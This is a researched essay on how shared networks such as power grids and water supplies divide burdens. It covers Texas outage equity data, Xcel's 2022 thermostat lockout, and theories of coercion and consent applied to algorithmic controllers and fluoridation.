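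The test used a synthetic copy of the Texas grid over five days in June 2021. The shutoffs were hypothetical, since Texas utilities have not historically used them to prevent wildfires. A conventional optimisation program, again not AI, selected which power lines to bury within a budget of $1 billion. At $7 million a mile, that was enough for about 140 miles. Any high-risk line that was not buried had to be switched off.

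Pollack and colleagues then added rules based on Justice40, a Biden administration policy that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of federal climate and energy investment to disadvantaged communities. One version reserved 40% of the budget for neighbourhoods that the government's screening tool rated as disadvantaged, and another reserved 40% of the reduction in lost power for those neighbourhoods. The table gives the percentage of each group's demand that went unmet.

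| Plan | Everyone | White | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22 | 1.12 | 2.52 |
| Minimise total loss | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Reserve 40% of the budget | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.07 |
| Reserve 40% of the reduction | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Minimise the worst-hit group's loss | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Both rules left Indigenous Texans worse off than a plan that ignored disadvantage. Pollack and colleagues repeated the test with a second index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reserving the budget raised the figure for Indigenous Texans to 1.18%, and reserving the reduction lowered it slightly, to 0.88%.

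They attribute much of this to what they call the curse of aggregation. An index describes the average resident of a census tract, which usually has a few thousand people. Suppose 4% of a tract's residents are Indigenous and 30% of them are poor, while the poverty rate among their neighbours is 12%. The tract's overall rate is 12.7%, which hides the poorer group almost completely. In the Texas data, Indigenous residents made up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where their share was highest. Three tracts at the 99th percentile for both Indigenous share and fire risk counted as not vulnerable on every index, including one the researchers had adapted to Texas wildfires.

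Aggregation is probably only part of the explanation. Many of these tracts are thinly populated, and some lines there would cost more than $100 million to bury. Money spent there protects fewer people, no matter how accurately an index identifies the tracts.

The method in the last row of the table drops the indices and protects groups directly, by minimising the largest percentage loss among five racial and ethnic groups. It cut the percentage loss for Indigenous residents by 23% compared with minimising total loss, but raised the overall loss by almost half. Combining it with the rule that reserves 40% of the reduction gave losses of 0.79% for Indigenous residents and 0.41% overall, which kept most of the protection with about half the increase in overall loss. This approach protects only the groups the designer lists, so an average could still hide the losses of a small group left off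 the list.

### Who lost power in Texas

Pollack and colleagues had to estimate each group's losses by assuming that everyone at a junction shared the losses there equally. Researchers could measure actual outages in Texas in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations across the state and ERCOT ordered local utilities to cut power to some customers. The utilities decided which circuits to switch off. Neither of the main accounts of these cuts describes AI as involved in the decisions.

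*Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) uses figures obtained from Austin's city-owned utility for the morning of 16 February. Across the city, 43% of customers had no power. In two East Austin ZIP codes, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, the figure was between 62% and 77%, while in neighbouring downtown it was 8%. But in some wealthy suburbs it was 89% or more, and the data showed no statistically significant link between income and outages across the city.

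The utility said the outages were uneven because it had spared circuits serving hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical facilities. Such a circuit can also serve hundreds of ordinary customers, who keep their power only because they live near a hospital. A constraint meant to protect patients therefore leaves other areas to absorb larger cuts. Local officials told Skibell and Lee that East Austin's shortage of critical facilities goes back to the city's history of segregation. Hospitals do not explain the whole pattern, though, because more than half of customers lost power in some ZIP codes with hospitals.

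Utilities normally share out cuts by rotating them. ERCOT's order was so large that many simply left some neighbourhoods off until the crisis ended.

*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) covers the whole state. It uses satellite images to find places that were darker than usual at night and matches them to census block groups, which typically have fewer than 2,000 residents. In the areas with the largest minority populations, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18–19% in predominantly white areas. An earlier estimate on the Rockefeller Foundation's website put these figures at 47% and 10–11%, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

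Income had a less obvious effect. The share of people without power was between 22% and 24% in every income group. After Shah et al. controlled for race and other factors, richer areas were more likely to lose power, especially where most residents belonged to minorities. Having a critical facility nearby lowered the chance of an outage by about 16%, too little to explain the racial gap.

Part of the gap arose because the counties hit hardest also had large minority populations. When the researchers compared areas within the same county, the odds of an outage still rose by about 1% for each percentage point of minority population. They do not claim to know why. They also could not distinguish deliberate cuts from storm damage in their images, so the figures show who lost power but do not establish that any utility chose them unfairly.

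### Sharing a shortage more evenly

Smaller circuits would let a utility keep a hospital running without supplying thousands of its neighbours, and would make it easier to rotate outages. With smart meters, the utility could even switch off individual homes. An energy researcher told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind Texas's meters could handle only a couple of thousand such requests a day, but the crisis would have required millions.

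Finer control doesn't settle how to share the cuts. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review of research on local grids, notes that maximising total welfare treats some customers unfairly because of where they are on the line. *Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards leximin division of electricity, which extends max-min by next helping the second worst-off participant, then the third, and so on.

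*Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Markets* (2025) trains AI agents to trade electricity between homes, with fairness included in the reward. Across 10,000 simulated training rounds, the three agents with batteries learned to earn more while the fairness scores stayed high. Load shedding would be a much harder test of this approach, because the controller would have to divide losses, rather than the benefits of trading, among people who cannot decline to take part.

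### The day the thermostats locked

Xcel's AC Rewards programme pays customers to let the company adjust their internet-connected thermostats. In Colorado they receive a $100 credit for joining and $25 for each year they stay. During a typical adjustment in 2020, Xcel first cooled the house, then raised the temperature setting by 4°F for four or six hours. Customers who got too hot could cancel the change at the thermostat.

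On 30 August 2022, equipment failed at Comanche 3, a 750 MW coal-fired power station, while hot weather was driving up demand. Xcel adjusted the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households and prevented them from overriding the change. It had used the programme 35 times in six years, and CPR News (2022) reported that customers could refuse on every earlier occasion. A company vice president said the plant had failed too quickly for Xcel to give notice. None of the news reports describes AI as playing a part in the decision.

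One customer, Tony Talarico, found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F, and others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Xcel vice president Emmett Romine defended the company, saying "It's a voluntary program" and pointing out that customers had accepted payment and agreed to give up some control.

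Under Xcel's rules, customers could normally opt out at any time, but WPXI reported that a rare system emergency could trigger an event that nobody could override. Talarico said he had no idea this was possible. CPR News found that the public website described the programme as a way to help on "the hottest summer days" and did not mention equipment failures.

The defence also does not apply to people who said they had never joined. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 in a follow-up report that his thermostat was locked even though he had not enrolled and had never received a reward. Another customer, Shen Lisa Bledsoe, paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner had broken. She was not in AC Rewards either, but a decade earlier she had signed up for Saver's Switch, an older Xcel scheme that turns air conditioners off and on.

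One practical argument for blocking the override is that customers are most likely to cancel on the hottest days, when the grid most needs their help. The next step may be rotating blackouts, which also affect people who never enrolled, and a warm house with working lights and a refrigerator is better than one with no power. But the thermostats could make up only a small part of the shortfall. If each of the 22,000 enrolled households used one kilowatt less, they would save 22 MW, about 3% of Comanche 3's capacity. Those households were about 1.5% of Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers, according to figures in Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022).

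Three years later, during another heatwave, Xcel asked every customer to set their thermostat to 78°F or higher from 3 pm to 10 pm. The City of Evans' *Xcel Energy encouraging power conservation amidst heat wave* passed on the request and warned that rotating outages were possible. Customers were free to ignore the request.

### What customers are told now

After the lockout, Romine told Denver7 that Xcel was looking for ways to communicate better, but also that it might use such programmes more often. Xcel's current enrolment page, run by EnergyHub, says customers can "opt out of any event, any time". Google's terms for Nest thermostat owners in Xcel's area allow a "critical" event at any hour, and say users can stop taking part by changing the temperature.

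These promises are clearer than the website CPR News described in 2022, but Xcel may still be able to block the override. Before the lockout, it also told customers they could opt out at any time, while keeping an exception for emergencies.

Refusing can also have consequences. In South Dakota, customers who left within 12 months had to repay the credit they received for joining, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019). In the business version of the programme, customers could cancel as many "voluntary events" as they needed, but Xcel could remove those who did so often, according to One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *Common questions about ecobee3 lite smart thermostats* (2020). In its managed car charging programme, Arizona's APS emails drivers who repeatedly interrupt their charging schedule, but does not penalise or remove them.

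### How often people override or leave

The best data on AC Rewards predates the lockout. The consulting firm Guidehouse surveyed customers about the 2020 season, when Xcel called 15 events. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the firm's report. After three of the events, 20% of respondents said they had opted out. But only 44% knew an event was taking place, and 44% of those who knew had opted out. Most of them had noticed the heat rather than a notification.

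A low override rate can therefore mean that customers did not know their thermostats had been adjusted. People who felt uncomfortable were more likely to notice, so 44% would not necessarily opt out if everybody knew. Still, a utility that judged its programme by the override rate could make the programme look more successful by telling customers less.

Discomfort is also hard to measure. Guidehouse also surveyed customers on a day with no event, and at least a third reported a change in comfort. Satisfaction was lowest after events on consecutive days.

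About 4% of customers left the programme each year on average, with rates between 2% and 9% depending on when they had joined, and close to 90% of respondents expected to stay. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, but customers who never notice an event have little reason to leave. Another utility that Guidehouse interviewed had a higher dropout rate among customers whose thermostat manufacturer was also adjusting the temperature to save energy. Xcel customers in two such schemes complained that they could not tell who was controlling the thermostat.

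There is no comparable dropout figure for the months after the lockout. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of that year, over 1,000 of whom came from opening the programme to Nest thermostats. The update does not mention the lockout or give the number who left, so it cannot show whether people quit in protest.

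Guidehouse had found that reluctance to give up control of the thermostat put people off joining. It advised Xcel to explain when and why events happened, and to "promote customer control of devices" in its marketing. In April 2022 Xcel announced that it would improve its communications about enrolment and events. Four months later, the lockout took away the control that Guidehouse had advised Xcel to promote.

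Some other utilities reduce reluctance by making enrolment the default when customers buy a thermostat through the utility's online shop. Customers who don't want to join must untick a box on the order form. Guidehouse lists this among the website features that utilities had found effective. It may produce a larger programme in which fewer people remember joining.

The households that join AC Rewards are unrepresentative of the public. Nearly all respondents owned their homes, and a typical household earned around $125,000 a year. The burden of these events therefore falls mostly on fairly well-off people who are paid for taking part, whereas a power cut affects everyone on the circuit. Their $25 for the year does not depend on how much they put up with, so in a year with 15 events it comes to $1.67 per event.

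### Batteries, cars and virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large group of home devices that a company controls together so that they can serve the grid as a power station would. Thermostats were among the early devices used this way, and companies now also manage car charging and home batteries. Programmes for reducing or shifting demand could meet about 6.5% of peak demand in organised wholesale markets, according to a 2025 assessment cited in *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature. Xcel plans to use such programmes to help cover a projected shortage of generating capacity.

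A company can have more control over a customer's battery than over a thermostat. By autumn 2022, Xcel had enrolled 150 customers in a battery trial and run 64 events. Under the terms in Tesla's *Energy Support*, the company may charge or discharge an enrolled battery "at any time and to any level", though it commits to "make efforts" to respect the owner's choices, including how much charge to keep in reserve and whether to opt out of an event. The terms do not specify whether AI or conventional software decides when to use the battery.

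The reserve matters most to people who need backup power. In December 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) warned customers along Colorado's Front Range of a likely wildfire shutoff. Tens of thousands of its customers could have a life-sustaining device that stops working in an outage, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out*. Xcel now offers eligible households up to $10,000 towards a battery. If a virtual power plant drained such a battery on a hot, windy afternoon and a shutoff followed that evening, the household would have less time to find help. A minimum reserve that the company could not override would prevent this, but it would leave less power for everyone else.

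Paying every household the same amount can also be unfair, because a company can call on some homes far more often than others. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026) treats fairness rules as a way to make up for flat-rate payments. It compares several definitions of fairness and finds that stricter enforcement is not always better.

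## When control becomes coercion and what counts as consent

Whether Xcel's thermostat lockout was coercive depends on what customers had agreed to and what they were entitled to if they refused. The same questions apply to a shared road, power grid or water supply, whether or not its controller uses AI.

### How a total leads to coercion

Improving the total outcome for a population need not coerce anyone. For example, a better-timed traffic signal can shorten everyone's trip. But a controller that minimises a total will put burdens wherever they add least to that total, and people who cannot leave have little power to stop it. Suppose moving house would cost a family $15,000. An operator that tracks only how many customers it loses could impose a burden worth almost that much on the family before it noticed any response. Such a burden may be unfair without being coercive. It becomes coercive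 when the operator uses it to make people comply, or when it leaves them no acceptable alternative.

Coercion can also come from treating individual choice as unwanted variation. Suppose a utility has enrolled 22,000 thermostats, each able to save one kilowatt. If 10% of customers override the controller on a mild day and 40% do so on the hottest day, the utility saves 19.8 MW on the mild day and 13.2 MW on the hottest. If it blocks overrides, it saves 22 MW on both days. A controller designed to maximise the megawatts saved will therefore score higher when customers cannot refuse.

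The utility could also make up the difference by recruiting more customers. To be sure of 18 MW on the hottest day, it would need 18,000 locked thermostats or 30,000 that customers could override. At $25 a year each, the extra 12,000 customers would cost $300,000 a year. An objective that places no value on people's ability to choose provides no reason to spend that money.

A controller can instead leave the override in place and try to influence the people who might use it. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, calls one form of this hypernudging. An ordinary nudge changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. Yeung's example is a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else. A hypernudge keeps adjusting. If a driver ignores a suggestion from Google Maps, for example, the app works out another from the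 car's new position and the current traffic. A hypernudge can draw on one person's past behaviour and on trends across the population, and it can reach millions of people at once.

A thermostat company could use the same method to learn which message, sent at which hour, makes each customer least likely to cancel. It might also get customers used to warmer houses, and then treat their new preference as evidence that they never minded.

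Yeung classes fully automated decisions as coercive design, and distinguishes them from systems that guide a person who still makes the final choice. Most hypernudges are of the second kind, so they are not coercive in this sense, though they may be manipulative. The distinction can become unclear if a nudge makes refusal painful enough. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* cites an argument that mirrors fitted to shopping trolleys could coerce some obese shoppers by making them ashamed of buying food.

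### Threats, offers and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote the most influential modern account of coercion in 1969. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P coerces Q into not doing something if:

1. P wants to stop Q from doing it.
2. P tells Q that doing it will lead P to bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it.
3. Q finds this credible.
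4. Q doesn't do it, partly to avoid the consequence.

This definition covers a robber's threat but leaves out direct force and threats that fail. Other philosophers disagree with both exclusions. J. R. Lucas, for example, treated imprisonment as the clearest case of coercion, although a locked cell confines prisoners whatever they decide.

Threats and offers have the same form. A robber proposes not to hurt someone who hands over a wallet, and a travel agent proposes to provide a holiday to someone who pays. The difference is whether refusing would leave the person worse off than a baseline, which is the situation they would otherwise be in. People who keep their wallets normally don't get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. The travel agent is making an offer, because people who refuse only miss a holiday they wouldn't normally get for free.

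The baseline can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning, but one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should beat or own him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

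Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory defines coercion in moral terms. A proposal coerces someone if carrying it out would wrong them and they are justified in giving in. "Do your job or I will fire you" is normally not coercive, because an employer may fire someone who doesn't work, but "sleep with me or I will fire you" is.

Wertheimer also accepted that claims about coercion serve different purposes in different settings. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on his work, uses the case of someone who demands $10,000 to rescue a drowning swimmer. Compared with leaving the swimmer to drown, this is an offer, but it is a threat if the rescuer has a duty to help for free. A third test is how the swimmer sees the proposal. Wertheimer did not think any one of these tests was right for every purpose.

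Other philosophers define coercion without first deciding whether it is wrong. They point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if the officer is right to do it. In Scott Anderson's account, coercion means using a large difference in power to limit what someone else can do. A utility that can switch off a house's supply from its control room has that kind of power over the people inside.

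### A locked thermostat and a rationed supply

Nozick's definition does not cover the thermostat lockout. Xcel made no threat that day, and customers did not choose to comply, because they could not change the setting. Under Lucas's definition, however, the lockout was a use of force, because it prevented people from doing something they could otherwise have done.

Xcel's invitation to join the programme, by contrast, was an offer by either baseline, because anyone who turned down the $100 credit kept their thermostat and their electricity supply. People who never joined had agreed to nothing. For those who did join, it matters whether their agreement covered an emergency lock. A customer who understood the emergency rule and signed up anyway has a weak complaint, because people can agree in advance to give up the power to change their minds. The complaint is much stronger if the customer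 relied on the promise that anyone could opt out.

A shortage makes it harder to say what people should be left with if they refuse. In an invented example based on the two districts, a utility has cut power to district A in all of the last 20 emergencies. It now offers to cut A's power in only half of future emergencies if residents let a controller run their air conditioners. If they refuse, it will keep cutting their power in every emergency.

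| Baseline | Cuts A would face in 20 emergencies | Effect of refusing, compared with the baseline | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has usually happened | 20 | No worse | An offer |
| An equal share between districts | 10 | Worse | A threat |
| A right to uninterrupted power | 0 | Worse | A threat |

No utility could meet the last baseline for everyone during a shortage, so the dispute is mainly between the first two. Choosing the first would let an operator gain bargaining power from past unfairness, because the worse it had treated a district, the more generous any relief would look. Engineers who judge an AI controller only by its improvement on last year's service are using this first baseline.

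The law may not supply a better baseline. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by residents of Jackson, Mississippi, that their city had violated the Constitution by knowingly letting them drink water contaminated with lead (Culliton, 2026, *Trump judge rules Americans have no right to safe drinking water*). The court called the alleged harm "grievous" but found no constitutional right to clean water. Nine states do protect such a right. If legal rights set the baseline, the same proposal could be a threat in one state and an offer in another, though most people would think a household has the same moral claim to water in both.

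An operator can also make an offer coercive by closing off other options. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it is actively keeping the other party from something better. A utility that banned households from running their own batteries during blackouts, then offered protection to those who gave up control of their thermostats, would meet this condition. Joel Feinberg went further and argued that an offer can coerce someone who has no acceptable alternative, even if the person making it did not cause the situation.

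Suppose a drought leaves enough water for 200 litres per household per day, and the utility fits a flow restrictor to any home that uses more. If this is a fair share, the rule is not coercive under Wertheimer's theory, while under Anderson's it is coercive but may be justified. Under either theory, the city still has to work out whether 200 litres is a fair share for a family of six or for someone on home dialysis.

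### Five candidates for consent

Consent would answer many of these objections, because it can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to surgery. But a network operator deals with millions of people it has never met, and it may get much weaker agreement from them than a surgeon gets from a patient.

Individual opt-in is the closest equivalent to informed consent. It requires people to understand what they are accepting and to be able to refuse without an unacceptable loss. It suits devices that a company can control separately, such as thermostats and home batteries. Even then, one account holder often signs for a whole household, including children and tenants who may be more affected by the heat.

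Opt-in also relies on terms that few people read. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. A short notice leaves out what people need to know, and a full one is too long and goes out of date as the system changes. A learned controller makes this worse if its operator later finds new uses for the data, because people cannot give informed consent to uses the operator has not thought of yet.

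Yeung points out that consenting to data collection is not consenting to manipulation. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food more prominently to influence customers' choices. Customers who stayed would arguably have agreed to the influence, but the nudge might then work less well. A utility that had trained its messages to discourage overrides would face the same problem if it explained this in every message.

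A second candidate is tacit consent, which people supposedly give by using the network. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The philosopher A. John Simmons later set out conditions under which silence can count as consent. People must know they have a choice, have a reasonable way to object by a known deadline, and be able to object without extreme harm. Turning on a tap meets none of these conditions, though paying for an express lane might if a free lane runs beside it.

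Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and reasonable, or did not know which position they would occupy. Appealing to it is most convincing when there is no time to ask. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient on this basis, and a grid operator with seconds to prevent a collapse can reasonably assume that customers would prefer some blackouts to a total one. The appeal is much weaker when there is time to ask. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

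A model trained on past behaviour can predict how each household would answer a request for consent, which makes it more tempting to act on the prediction instead of asking. If the predictions were right for 95% of a million households, they would still be wrong for 50,000. Better accuracy would reduce that number, but a correct prediction still isn't permission. A person who would have lent their car to a neighbour still has reason to object if the neighbour correctly guesses this and takes the car without asking.

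Compensation goes further than the Kaldor–Hicks test, because someone actually pays the losers. Whether payment amounts to consent depends on who sets the price. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, others can take a thing only if its owner accepts the price, whereas under a liability rule they can take it if they pay what a court or an official decides it is worth. A utility that cuts power to a street and pays each home $25 is using a liability rule. The payment may make the outage fairer, but the residents have not agreed to it.

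A property rule would require real agreement, but individuals could hold out for more money. If a new power line would save $10 million but needed permission from 1,000 landowners, each could demand a large share of the savings before signing. Some people would refuse any price. Others might accept a small payment because they needed the money for food, and philosophers disagree about whether offers to people in that position are coercive.

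The last candidate is democratic authorisation. It requires a fair procedure in which the people affected have an equal say, enough information, and a later chance to reverse the decision. It can produce a decision that covers a whole network, but not everybody's consent. If 51% of a city votes for a controller, the other 49% have refused. They may still have a duty to accept the result if they had a fair chance of winning and can try again. This argument is much weaker for a small district that loses every vote on where the blackouts go.

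People also tend to vote on general questions, such as whether to fund a traffic system, and leave engineers to set the weights in its objective. A vote can lose its authority if the organisation it empowers has manipulated the voters. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* treats the activities of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica as a threat to the connection between democratic processes and the right to govern. A utility that used customer data to tailor its messages before a referendum on its own powers would raise the same concern.

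### Why everyone cannot agree

Large networks cannot rely on unanimous consent. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 adults independently has a 99.9% chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that they all accept it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. More persuasion would not help if people wanted incompatible things, because everyone on a grid shares one frequency and everyone on a water main gets the same water, with or without added fluoride.

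Giving everyone a veto still imposes a decision, because it favours whichever setting came first. If one person blocks a change, everyone else has to live with the old setting, which they may never have accepted.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that as the share of people who must agree to a decision rises, each person is less likely to be outvoted, but reaching a decision takes more time and effort. Sensible people could therefore all agree to a rule that lets some of them be outvoted later. Decisions made under that rule have unanimous consent behind them only if everyone did agree to the rule. Hardly anybody has explicitly agreed to their country's constitution, so in practice the argument usually rests on hypothetical consent.

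Some philosophers think the demand for individual consent is misplaced here. Onora O'Neill argued in 2004 that informed consent cannot be the standard for public health measures that have to be the same for everyone. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. For example, a driver who cannot see a queue beyond the next hill may do better by obeying a speed sign. John Stuart Mill allowed society to compel people in order to prevent harm to others, which would cover limiting electricity use that could black out a neighbour's home.

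Simmons replied that an institution's usefulness does not give it authority over any particular person. A company that could manage someone's finances better than they do would still need their permission. On this view, an operator that lacks people's consent may sometimes be justified in acting, for instance to prevent a disaster, but people have no general duty to obey it.

Mill's principle also does not justify measures that mainly protect people from the results of their own choices. He thought a person's own good was a reason to persuade them but not to compel them. Adding fluoride to tap water has long been a test of this limit.

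### Fluoride in the water

Fluoride strengthens tooth enamel. American utilities that add it to drinking water aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre, and people make this decision without AI. Once a utility adds it, everyone who drinks the water takes in more fluoride, including people who object.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that fluoridation reduces cavities by about 25% and saves $20 in health care for every dollar spent, according to Pluribus News. In 2024, a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found a smaller benefit in studies done since 1975, when fluoride toothpaste had become common. Starting fluoridation reduced the average number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by about 0.24 per child, though the margin of error included no benefit. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because if children would otherwise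 average one affected tooth each, a 25% reduction would be 0.25 teeth per child.

The best-established harm is fluorosis, a usually mild change in the appearance of tooth enamel. An earlier Cochrane review estimated that about 12% of people exposed to 0.7 mg/L have marks that might bother them. The more serious dispute is over children's intelligence. In 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 mg/L is associated with lower IQ, but it did not have enough data to tell whether 0.7 mg/L has any effect. A federal judge went further that year, finding "ample support" for a risk of losing more than four IQ points, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride*.

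The different conclusions partly reflect different standards. Regulators often want people's exposure to be ten times lower than the level at which harm appears, and 1.5 mg/L is only about twice the American target. A chemical can therefore fail a safety test even if nobody has shown harm at the level people drink. Medical groups such as the American Academy of Pediatrics reply that the worrying studies involve much more fluoride than American utilities add.

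Opponents also object that fluoridation, even if harmless, is medical treatment, which normally requires each patient's consent. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "forced medication", according to ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation*. A doctor would also adjust a medicine to the patient, but a utility controls only the concentration in the whole population's water, so each person's dose depends on how much they drink. At the target of 0.7 mg/L, someone who drinks half a litre a day gets 0.35 mg of fluoride from it, while someone who drinks three litres gets 2.1 mg.

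Supporters of fluoridation reply that fluoride occurs naturally in water, often at lower levels than utilities aim for and sometimes at higher ones, so a utility is only adjusting what was already there. This weakens the idea that untreated water is a neutral baseline, but it does not show that a utility has the right to add more fluoride. Supporters also compare fluoride with chlorine, which utilities add without asking each customer. The comparison is imperfect because chlorine kills germs that can spread from person to person, while tooth decay mostly harms the person who has it.

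A stronger reply is that fluoridation may protect children from the results of other people's choices, which Mill's principle could allow. A five-year-old does not choose whether to brush, and children whose parents cannot afford a dentist have the most to gain. The opposing argument is that other parents have the right to decide for their own children, and some of them think the risk outweighs the benefit of sparing a quarter of a tooth from decay.

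People on each side can also get what they want privately, but at different prices. An objector in a town with fluoridation may need a filter that costs hundreds of dollars, while a supporter in a town without it can buy fluoride toothpaste for a few dollars. Leaving fluoride out therefore costs people who disagree with the town's choice less, provided that families who need the toothpaste buy and use it, though supporters of fluoridation doubt that enough of them will.

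### The intervention ladder

In *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an intervention ladder that ranks such policies by how much they interfere with people's choices. The higher a policy is on the ladder, the stronger the justification it needs. The table lists the Council's rungs from lowest to highest, with examples.

| Rung | Tooth decay | Peak electricity demand |
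|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Survey children's teeth | Measure demand |
| Provide information | Teach brushing at school | Warn of a shortage |
| Enable choice | Give away fluoride toothpaste | Give away smart thermostats |
| Change the default | Stock fluoride toothpaste unless customers ask for another kind | Enrol buyers who don't untick a box |
| Offer incentives | Pay for check-ups | Pay customers who take part |
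| Use disincentives | Tax sugary drinks | Charge more at peak hours |
| Restrict choice | Ban sugary drinks in schools | Limit how low a thermostat can go |
| Eliminate choice | Fluoridate the only affordable supply | Lock the thermostat |

Fluoridation belongs near the top of the ladder for a family that cannot afford a filter or bottled water, and somewhat lower for one that can. The ladder also describes the Xcel lockout well, since the programme moved from offering incentives to eliminating choice in one afternoon.

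The Council asked how the benefits of fluoridation compare with the risks, whether a policy lower on the ladder could achieve the same result, and what role consent should play where there might be harm. It concluded that local and regional democratic procedures were the best way to decide, and it did not declare fluoridation right or wrong everywhere.

Griffiths and West argued in 2015 that the ladder wrongly treats almost every intervention as a loss of freedom. Education and better health can enable people to do more, and doing nothing can leave them exposed to commercial pressure. They proposed a ladder with positive rungs as well as negative ones. Fluoridation arguably increases the freedom of a child who avoids a painful infection and can stay in school, even though the parents lose some control over the water.

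### American law on fluoride in late 2026

The main federal case on fluoridation is about whether it poses an unreasonable risk, not whether anyone consented to it. In 2016, campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban the practice under a law on toxic substances. The agency refused, and they sued. After two trials, the judge ruled in September 2024 that adding fluoride at 0.7 mg/L presents an unreasonable risk, and ordered the EPA to respond.

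The Ninth Circuit appeals court set that ruling aside on 21 May 2026 in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), finding that the lower court had taken over the case from the parties. Both sides had agreed to leave the National Toxicology Program's review out of the first trial, but the judge paused the case for a year and a half to wait for new studies and the finished review, then insisted on considering the review. The lower court must now decide again using only the evidence from the first trial.

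The appeals court did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, 2026). The campaigners got an extension until 18 October 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). The EPA has also begun a separate review of fluoride's toxicity, which it calls expedited (Water Online, *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*).

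States and towns make most decisions about fluoridation. Pluribus News counted 14 states in 2025 that required at least some larger water systems to add fluoride. Utah and Florida banned it statewide that year, and legislators elsewhere were considering similar laws in 2026, according to CareQuest Institute's *2026 Community Water Fluoridation Policy State Legislative Activity* (2026).

Utah's ban on fluoridating public water means residents who object no longer have to drink added fluoride, but it also takes the decision away from communities. Towns previously needed a majority vote to start or stop fluoridation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation*. About half the state's people had fluoridated water in 2020. The new law forbids local governments to require or even permit it, according to ADA News' *Utah becomes first state to ban community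 water fluoridation*, so towns that want fluoridation can no longer vote for it.

Louisiana's legislature, by contrast, began with a proposal for a statewide fluoride ban but ended up letting local governments hold elections on removing fluoride. States Newsroom's *Locals in Louisiana could soon vote to remove fluoride from drinking water* (2026) explains that if a water system crosses local boundaries, every governing body in its area must call an election. One council that declined could apparently block the change for its neighbours, creating the same veto problem on a smaller scale. The governor signed the bill on 2 June, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *SB4* (2026).

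### What makes algorithmic power legitimate

A good purpose and a majority vote may not be enough to justify a controller's power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, studies computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what options they have. He argues that anyone who justifies such power has to explain what it is for, how they use it and why they are the right people to hold it.

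A programme for cutting electricity in emergencies can serve a good purpose, preventing the grid from collapsing, and still be run badly. The operator could keep the order of the cuts secret, apply the rules differently to similar streets, or give residents no way to correct a mistake. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* explains that, for Lazar, people must use power in the right way as well as for the right purpose. Even with a fair procedure, the wrong people could hold that power if a software supplier set the priorities and answered to nobody in the city.

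Lazar connects these standards to three democratic values: people should be free from arbitrary interference, stand as equals, and be able to together shape the rules they live under. He also sets a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether they are governed legitimately. An operator must therefore explain its decisions to the public, even if they are all correct.

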